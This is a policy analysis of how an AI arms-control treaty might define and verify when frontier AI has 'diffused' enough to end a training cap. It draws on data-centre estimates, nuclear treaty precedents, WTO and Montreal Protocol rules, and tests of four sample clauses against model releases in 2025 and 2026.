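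Estimating the number of chips from a site's power is harder, because Epoch usually has to guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. At Omaha the computing equipment now supports about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028 Epoch expects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or almost 2,300 per megawatt, because Google will have installed newer chips. An observer who saw a 40 MW site without knowing which chips it held could estimate its capacity at anywhere from about 34,000 to about 92,000 H100-equivalents.

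Overhead images don't show who is using the chips or for what. A site training a new model looks the same as one answering questions from the public. AI companies rent computing power from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's own Omaha site, but marks even that as speculative.

The largest problem for a treaty is that small sites are hard to detect. Epoch warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW. A 10^26 run needs about 38 MW, or somewhat over 50 MW with cooling and other overheads, so a state could have the capability the treaty counts without outsiders reliably noticing. The equipment for a 10^25 run needs 4 MW and could fit inside an ordinary office data centre. Satellite images can show the leaders' construction, but the states that determine whether the count is four or five are building smaller sites, which the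 images may miss.

Two parties could also read the same image differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its competing model to private clients. An inspectorate would need written rules for interpreting the images, and preferably the right to visit a site when the images were inconclusive.

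### Buildings that go up within a year, and who owns them

The definition of "able" also has to include a date. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months. A state with no suitable cluster in January could therefore have one by summer. Land clearing gives outsiders some warning, and Epoch AI assumes that a site normally starts operating about 150 days after its last roof is installed. A state that put chips into an existing building would give neither signal.

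Few states would lack the electricity to train at these scales. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW of data centres at about 90 percent of Britain's generating capacity, half of France's and a quarter of Japan's. The 38 MW needed for a 10^26 run is about 0.1 percent of Britain's capacity.

If the treaty counted every state that could build such a site within 12 months, it would count nearly every state with $1.5 billion to spend and a supplier willing to sell it the chips. The United States could then lower the count by refusing export licences or raise it by granting them to a few friendly governments. A trigger based on chips already installed has a milder form of the same weakness, because export licensing decisions in one year determine how many chips states have the next.

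The count depends on whether data centres are assigned to the state where they are located or the state whose companies own them. In June 2025 The New York Times, using data from Oxford University researchers, reported that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of those that other organisations used for AI work. Any such centre would very likely have the 320 chips that a 10^24 run needs, so about 32 states could have trained at that scale in 2025 if centres are counted by location, and far fewer if they are counted by ownership.

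Counting by territory would also let a cloud company add a state to the list just by putting a 40 MW site there. The treaty could instead count a host state only after developers based there had trained a model of a stated size on the site's chips without the owner's help. Part of the count would then again be based on what states have done.

### Two treaties that had to count capable states

Nuclear diplomats faced a similar choice between deeds and means, and they settled it differently in two treaties.

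The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Explosions are good to count because other governments could detect them with seismographs and from airborne fallout, and none of the five had any reason to hide its tests. The cut-off had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to qualify, and India's 1974 test did not change its legal position.

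The rule is clear because it considers only whether a state had exploded a nuclear device by the cutoff date. Most experts believe Israel has had nuclear weapons since before the treaty, but it has never openly tested one, so the rule does not count it as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty that counted only publicly released models would similarly miss a state that trained in secret. Nor could it copy the fixed date. A diffusion condition is meant to count new arrivals, so its list has to stay open, which brings back the incentive to qualify that the 1967 date removed.

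The closest AI equivalent to a nuclear explosion, as evidence of capability, is the release of a model that others can test. But a release shows performance more reliably than training scale. Outsiders cannot check how much data the developer used, so the same model might have been trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to take effect only when every state that might plausibly build a bomb had joined. Its negotiators used the presence of nuclear reactors to identify those states, rather than trying to judge which were capable. They took the states that had participated in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and kept those that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's published lists of power and research reactors. Annex 2 of the treaty names the resulting 44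 states.

Using a neutral agency's existing list left little room for dispute, and having a reactor is a fair though crude sign of nuclear skill. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is among the 44 because it had a research reactor, though nobody thought it was close to building a bomb. Kazakhstan had reactors but is not among the 44 because it did not participate in the conference. The United Arab Emirates has since started up four large power reactors but is also excluded, because the treaty's list never changes.

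The 44 states also illustrate the danger of requiring every state on a list to act. The test ban cannot take effect until all of them ratify it, and after 30 years it is still not in force because several, including the United States and China, have not done so. If an AI treaty kept its cap until every state on a list had reached a given level, one state could keep the cap in place by staying below that level. A rule such as "any six of these 20" would avoid that.

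The AI equivalent of the reactor lists would be a register of computing clusters above a stated size, kept by an international agency with the right to inspect them. No such agency exists. The reactor lists worked because governments had been reporting reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency for decades, for reasons unrelated to the test ban. If a register were created specially for a diffusion condition, governments would know from the start that their entries could affect whether the condition was met, and could report accordingly.

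### How scholars count states that could build a bomb

Political scientists have worked for decades on nuclear latency, a state's ability to build a nuclear weapon that it has not yet built. One broad way to measure it is to add up a state's general resources. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, scored states on seven components, including uranium deposits, electricity production, nitric acid production and the availability of metallurgists and nuclear engineers. The other way is to look for the hardest step, making the explosive material. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost Nuclear*, recorded every plant they could find for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from 1939 to 2012, and found them in 32 countries.

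Depending on the definition, the list could include the 44 states with reactors, the 32 that have ever built an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or the fewer than 20 that have one running today. South Korea ranks near the top on a score based on resources because it has about two dozen power reactors, a large chemical industry and plenty of engineers. It is missing from lists of working plants because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant in operation. The lists differ because each definition measures something slightly different about how long a state would need to build a weapon.

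Anyone measuring AI latency would face the same choice. Chips correspond to the enrichment plant because they are the scarce and expensive step, while engineers, electricity and money correspond to the general resources. A list based on chips would be shorter and easier to check, but it would miss a state that had excellent engineers and needed only an export licence to gain the capability. The parties might be most worried about such a state.

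## Writing the condition and testing it on 2025 and 2026

Whichever measure the parties choose, they have to turn it into a treaty condition that specifies when a cap ends. Wording that seems clear during negotiations can prove ambiguous when applied to real models. The four sample conditions below are written as a negotiator might first propose them.

- Score condition: "The limit shall end when an open-weight model reaches GPT-5's score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index."
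- Lag condition: "The limit shall end when open-weight models trail closed models by an average of three months or less."
- Compute condition: "The limit shall end when a developer publishes the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP."
- Seven-state condition: "The limit shall end when seven states have a model no more than twelve months behind the leading model."

Suppose a treaty with these clauses had entered into force on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and no developer had changed its plans because of it.

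| Condition | Date on which the limit ends | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 |
| Lag | 30 October 2025 | Epoch AI reports an average lag of three months |
| Compute | Has not ended | No known open-weight run exceeds 10^26 FLOP |
| Seven states | End of October 2025 | Microsoft counts seven countries, the last 11.6 months behind |

A close reading of three of the clauses does not support the dates on which they appear to end the cap. Two appear to end it within three months, and the third after eight.

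### Reaching GPT-5's score

In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Kimi K2.6 is the first open-weight model above 150. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out 13 days earlier and scores 149.94. In a later edition of the index that runs to mid-June, Epoch AI gives the same model 150.67, so the limit would have ended on 7 April instead.

Epoch's tables also leave blank whether GLM-5.1 is open-weight. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* lists GLM-5.1 as the next-best open model after Kimi K2.6. A secretariat would have needed an outside source like this to apply the clause.

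A cautious negotiator might ask for the lower end of the 90 percent interval to reach 150. No open-weight model had done that by mid-June 2026. The closest was GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, which scores 152.7 with a lower end of 149.0. But GPT-5 would fail this test too, because its interval starts at 147.3. A rule meant to confirm that a model had matched GPT-5 would therefore require the model to be clearly better than GPT-5.

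A negotiator who wanted the cap gone could instead ask that only the upper end of a model's interval reach 150, arguing that such a model has plausibly caught up. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B released on 25 July 2025 scores only 145.8 in the May table, but its interval extends to 153.0, so the cap would have ended on the day the treaty began.

| Wording of the score condition | Date on which the limit ends |
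|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval reaches 150 | 7 August 2025 |
| Score reaches 150, June edition | 7 April 2026 |
| Score reaches 150, May edition | 20 April 2026 |
| Score reaches 152, June edition | 16 June 2026 |
| Lower end of the interval reaches 150 | Not by mid-June 2026 |

The last row may also depend on the edition. Epoch AI put the lower end of the interval for OpenAI's o1 3.0 points below its score in the May table and about 1.8 points below in a September table. If GLM-5.2's interval narrowed in the same proportion, its lower end would be about 150.5, and the strictest wording would have ended the limit on 16 June. Stronger open models have also come out since. A model with an interval as wide as GLM-5.2's in the June edition would need a score of about 153.7 to pass.

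### The average that moved from three months to four

Whether the lag condition is met depends on the period over which analysts average the lag. Epoch AI put the average at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. If the first reading lifted the cap permanently, the cap would have ended on 30 October 2025, but if the cap depended on the latest reading, it would have been back in force by the end of May 2026.

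A clause could also average over the whole record since 2023. Epoch's estimate is three months for 34 months of that record and four months for another five. Excluding the two months that neither estimate covers, the average is 3.1 months, which exceeds a limit of "three months or less" unless the secretariat rounds to whole months, as Epoch does. Because Epoch's two estimates are rounded, it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether the true average is above or below three months.

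A clause written in points would have had the same problem. The gap grew only from 7 points to 8, and the 90 percent interval for the second estimate runs from 7 to 11. A state that wanted the cap lifted could argue that the gap had not changed, while a state that wanted to keep it could cite Epoch's stricter estimate of six months.

### The missing training run

Recent open-weight models have used less compute than Llama 3.1-405B, which was already below the threshold at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP according to the May table, about a tenth of the threshold.

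DeepSeek's flagship runs almost tripled in size in the 16 months between V3 and V4 Pro. If they kept growing at that pace, they would pass 10^26 early in 2029, years after the score condition had gone out of date. But with a threshold of 10^25, Llama 3.1-405B would have satisfied the compute condition in July 2024, a year before GPT-5 existed.

The wording "has not ended" also goes beyond what anyone can prove. Epoch gives no compute estimate for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 or GLM-5.2, the models that matter for the score condition. They probably used far less than 10^26 FLOP, judging by their predecessors. But the treaty would leave the cap in place because nobody had shown that the run was large enough, and only its developer could show it.

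### Seven states by twelve days

Microsoft's summary of its report puts the last of the seven countries, Israel, "just 11 months" behind the United States. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives the figure from the report's table as 11.6 months. Israel therefore met a twelve-month limit by 0.4 months, or about twelve days. It would have met an eleven-month limit using the summary's figure but not the table's.

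The clause leaves unclear whether the leader counts as one of the seven. If the leader doesn't count, only six states qualified. The clause also doesn't specify how to assign a laboratory to a country, so Google DeepMind's model may or may not count for Britain. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom in one table and under the United States in the May 2026 table.

The clause also doesn't say when to measure. On the day of Microsoft's report, Britain was about 15 months behind, and the condition failed for that reason alone.

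### Why the answers differ

The release of Kimi K2.6 affected the four conditions differently. It raised the best open-weight score above 150, meeting the score condition and ending the cap. It narrowed the gap with closed models, but only until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later. It did not change the count of states, because China was already on the list, and nobody outside Moonshot knows whether it brought the compute condition closer to being met.

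The score condition tracks what anyone can possess, and once met it stays met unless the scores are corrected. The lag condition compares two groups that are both advancing, so several good closed models released close together can reverse it. The compute condition measures the size of an effort regardless of its result, and the seven-state condition measures who can build models. The four conditions give dates ranging from October 2025 to some time after 2028, whereas a government that treated them all as rough measures of "spread" would have expected the dates to fall within a few months of each other.

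### Two treaty clauses that rest on outside statistics

Some existing treaties contain numerical tests. The World Trade Organization (WTO) subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting but exempts poorer members. Article 27 ends the exemption for a product once the country is "export competitive" in it, meaning that its exports have reached at least 3.25 percent of world trade in that product for two consecutive calendar years. The country can notify the other members that it has met the test, or any member can ask the WTO Secretariat to calculate the share. The poorest members then have eight years to phase out the subsidies.

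The most thorough test of the clause has been India's textile industry. In January 2003 the United States asked the Secretariat to calculate India's share for every year from 1996, according to the Indian government's answer in *Export Competitiveness in Textiles* (2003), a record from the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. A calculation in March 2010 settled the question. It showed that India had crossed 3.25 percent in textiles and clothing in 2005 and 2006, according to the Lok Sabha's *Subsidy to Textile Sector* (2012). The result came more than three years after the end of 2006.

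The government accepted that arithmetic in parliament and also asked the WTO what counts as a product and in which year the eight years begin. The customs classification puts cotton in one broad chapter and cotton yarn in a narrower heading within it, and a country can hold 3.25 percent of world trade in one but not the other. The United States counted the eight years from the second year above the threshold and wanted the subsidies gone by January 2015. India counted from 2010, when the WTO raised the matter, and claimed it had until January 2018, as Eximguru reported. In March 2015 the Indian government still gave 2018 as the deadline (Lok Sabha, *Export Incentives*, 2015). The United States had by then asked for another calculation, because India had reached the threshold in 191 of the narrower headings between 2008 and 2012.

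The same article exempts India from the ban only while its income per head stays below $1,000 in constant 1990 dollars. The Secretariat publishes that figure every year. World Trade Scanner's *US Files WTO Challenge Over India Export Subsidy Schemes* reports that India exceeded that limit in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The United States concluded that all the export subsidies had to end, whereas India said it could withdraw them gradually. In October 2019, a WTO panel rejected India's claim to extra time, as Fortune (2019) reported. The US trade office's announcement, *United States Wins WTO Challenge to Indian Export Subsidies* (USTR, 2019), valued the subsidies at more than $7 billion a year. India appealed, but within weeks the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear cases, because the United States had blocked new appointments. The two governments settled the dispute in 2023.

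So the numbers held up better than the wording. Nobody seems to have argued that 3.25 should be 3.5, but governments spent years arguing over the meaning of "product", the starting date, and what a country must do after it crosses the threshold.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country may delay its compliance by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per head a year. A developing country of a billion people that used 0.29 kilograms each would qualify with a total of 290,000 tonnes, while one of a million people that used 0.31 kilograms each would not, though its total would be only 310 tonnes. The drafters evidently cared more about fairness between people than about the total amount in the air.

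They also limited how much a country could gain by manipulating its consumption. A delaying country's allowance is its average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever is lower. A government could have encouraged factories to use more in those years to earn a bigger allowance, but averaging weakens the effect of one inflated year, and the ceiling limits the reward for inflating all three. UNEP's original text let countries qualify only within ten years of the Protocol's entry into force in January 1989. The amended text gives the same deadline as a date, 1 January 1999.

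The parties used the test to classify countries once and have kept that classification. When they later added other groups of chemicals, they gave the same countries later deadlines without testing them again. Under the newest schedule, developing countries, a group that still includes South Korea, continue their reductions until the 2040s. This has kept arguments about eligibility to a minimum, but some countries still receive concessions they no longer need.

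An AI treaty cannot rely on the kinds of sources behind these figures, because nobody collects comparable official statistics on AI capability. Customs offices record trade for their own purposes, and ozone reports give the tonnes of chemicals made, bought or sold.

### A clause that leaves less to argue about

The record above suggests a longer version of the score condition:

1. The reference is GPT-5 as OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025.
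2. A Testing Body, whose members the parties appoint on signing, shall test open-weight models on questions that it writes and keeps secret.
3. A model passes if it beats the reference by two index points, and does so again six months later on new questions.
4. The Testing Body shall publish its finding within 90 days of the second test.
5. If it publishes no finding by then, the limit ends, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to extend it, once, for six months.

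If the June edition is used in place of the secret tests, GLM-5.2 is the first model to pass, on 16 June 2026. The second test falls on 16 December, and the finding is due by the middle of March 2027. The short version of the condition ended the limit on 20 April 2026, so the extra safeguards delay the end by almost eleven months. Real secret tests would probably lengthen the delay, since open models lag about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones.

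It is safer for the condition to name a reference model than a score, because Epoch anchors its scale to GPT-5 today but could anchor a future edition to something else. However, the Testing Body could use new questions only if it could also put them to GPT-5, which OpenAI could withdraw or change. The parties would have to persuade OpenAI to deposit the model's parameters, or choose an open-weight model as the reference from the start. An open-weight reference would be easier to check but would start from a lower level of capability.

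The Testing Body has to exist before anyone has a stake in a particular result. If the parties chose testers after a strong model appeared, each would nominate the institute whose figures it liked. The Permanent Group of Experts in the WTO subsidies agreement is a useful model for membership. The agreement, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *GATT 1994 Subsidies CVD*, provides for five independent experts, one of whom the members replace every year. But a rule for replacing members does little good if one state can block every appointment, as happened with the WTO's Appellate Body. An AI treaty could let sitting testers stay on until their successors arrive.

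The margin allows for score revisions that don't reflect a change in the model. Between the May and June editions, GPT-5.5 Pro gained 1.9 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6, though neither model had changed. A two-point margin would cover both revisions. A margin in points also works better here than a rule based on uncertainty intervals, because intervals shrink as testers add questions. Under such a rule, the Testing Body could influence the result by choosing how many tests to run.

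The required period matters most for conditions that follow the frontier. Suppose the limit ended whenever the best open-weight model came within seven points of the best closed one. By the scores in the May table, this was true for nine days, from Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 until OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models on 5 February. It was true again for the three days between the releases of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. The condition therefore held on 12 of the first 148 days of the year, and any one of those days would have ended the limit. A requirement of 90 consecutive days would have excluded both spells. When the reference is fixed and the model is published, the second test mainly guards against leaked questions and lucky runs.

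The WTO agreement sets no deadline for calculating export shares, and India's experience shows what happens without one. The American foreign-availability office had deadlines but missed them. Some delay is unavoidable. In May, about a month after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release, Epoch's table had no score for the model because too few benchmark results existed. Ninety days should be enough for a body that runs its own tests.

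If a deadline has no stated result, the parties can do little more than complain once it passes. The WTO agreement has a better rule for countervailing duties, the extra tariffs that a country may charge on subsidised imports. These duties expire after five years unless the authorities find, in a review begun before then, that the subsidies and the harm would probably continue. However, a duty stays in force during the review, which normally takes up to a year, so a government can keep a duty in force for longer by opening one.

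States will withhold money or staff from the Testing Body if they prefer the outcome that takes effect when it misses its deadline. The draft above ends the cap in that case because outsiders can test an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation, which leaves few honest reasons for missing the deadline. Parties that fear the next generation of models more than they value the freedom to train them would keep the cap by default, and should then expect long delays.

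### Combining the measures

Negotiators who cannot agree on one measure may want to use several. The four sample conditions give very different results depending on how many of them the treaty requires to be met.

| Rule | Date on which the limit ends |
|---|---|
| Any one or any two of the four | End of October 2025 |
| Any three, counting past readings | 20 April 2026 |
| Any three, counting only current readings | Has not ended |
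| All four | Has not ended |

The two middle rows differ because the lag condition held in October 2025 but had lapsed by the following spring. The outcome would depend on whether a past reading still counts, a detail that would be easy to forget.

Suppose each condition had a one-in-ten chance each year of wrongly registering spread, and the errors were independent. A treaty that ended its cap when any one of the four conditions was met would have a 34 percent chance each year of ending it wrongly. If the treaty required all four, this would happen about once in ten thousand years. But requiring all four would also make the treaty more likely to miss real spread. If each condition independently had a one-in-ten chance of missing it, the treaty would miss it 34 percent of the time.

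Real errors are not independent, because one release can move several measures at once. If Meta had published Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, for example, the score condition would have ended the cap that day, even in the version that requires the lower end of the interval to reach 150, and the lag would also have shortened. People would also try to influence whether the conditions are met. If meeting any one condition lifts the cap, somebody who wants it lifted can choose the easiest, such as the seven-state count with its twelve days to spare. If all four are required, preventing any one of them from being met keeps the cap in place, and developers could do that by never disclosing their training compute.

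A score could instead start a review without lifting anything by itself. Similarly, Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol scheduled a review of the developing countries' situation for 1995 at the latest, and made certain later changes to their obligations wait for the review's conclusions. The article now records the result, including a ten-year delay in applying limits the parties had adopted in London in 1990.

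The measure can be rough under this arrangement, because a false alarm leads only to a review. The parties could use a public index with no margin to open a review, and reserve secret tests, chip counts and evidence of dangerous abilities for the decision. Under the sample score condition, a six-month review would have opened on 20 April 2026 and closed on 20 October. The reviewers would have had four days to consider Epoch AI's finding of 16 October that open models trail by six to seven months in hacking. They would have missed its report of 29 October on GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks, which is more relevant to a cap meant to prevent misuse. The reviewers should therefore be able to reopen a decision if new evidence of a specified kind appears.

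The review needs a deadline and a default outcome, or the parties could keep talking while the cap stayed in place. States will also lobby any reviewers who have discretion. The Montreal parties limit this by voting in two blocs. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries under Article 5 and a majority of the rest. An AI treaty could require a majority of the states that have trained frontier models and a majority of those that have not.

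### Who gains from each rule

Each condition gives certain actors the power to end the cap or to keep it.

| Condition | Who could end the cap | Who could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A developer with a strong unpublished model, such as Meta in April 2026 | The Chinese government, by stopping its companies from publishing |
| Lag | The leading closed developers, by holding back new models | The same developers, by releasing models sooner |
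| Compute | xAI, by publishing Grok 4 | Any developer that keeps its training compute secret |
| Seven states | A government that pays for one more good model | A foreign buyer of the seventh state's only strong laboratory |

The actors who could end a cap are not always the ones who would benefit from ending it. Chinese companies made all the open-weight models that reached 150 in the first half of 2026. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so they would have gained most from permission to train larger models. Moonshot's release could have given them that permission, and a Chinese government that foresaw this would have had a reason to delay it.

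The lag condition suits the leading closed developers best, because they can move it in either direction by changing when they release models. The compute condition suits governments that want a long cap, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a trailing developer needs. It also leaves a way out for any company that has already trained a very large model. The seven-state condition favours middle powers, because each state counts equally. In late 2025 Israel counted as much as China, so a treaty party that needed a seventh state would have had good reason to court Israel.

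States without large clusters gain little from any of the four. A country that can run Kimi K2.6 but cannot train at 10^26 FLOP would help trigger the end of the cap, but only other states could use the resulting freedom. It would do better under a review in which it had a vote, because it could ask for something in return for agreeing to lift the cap, such as a share of computing capacity.
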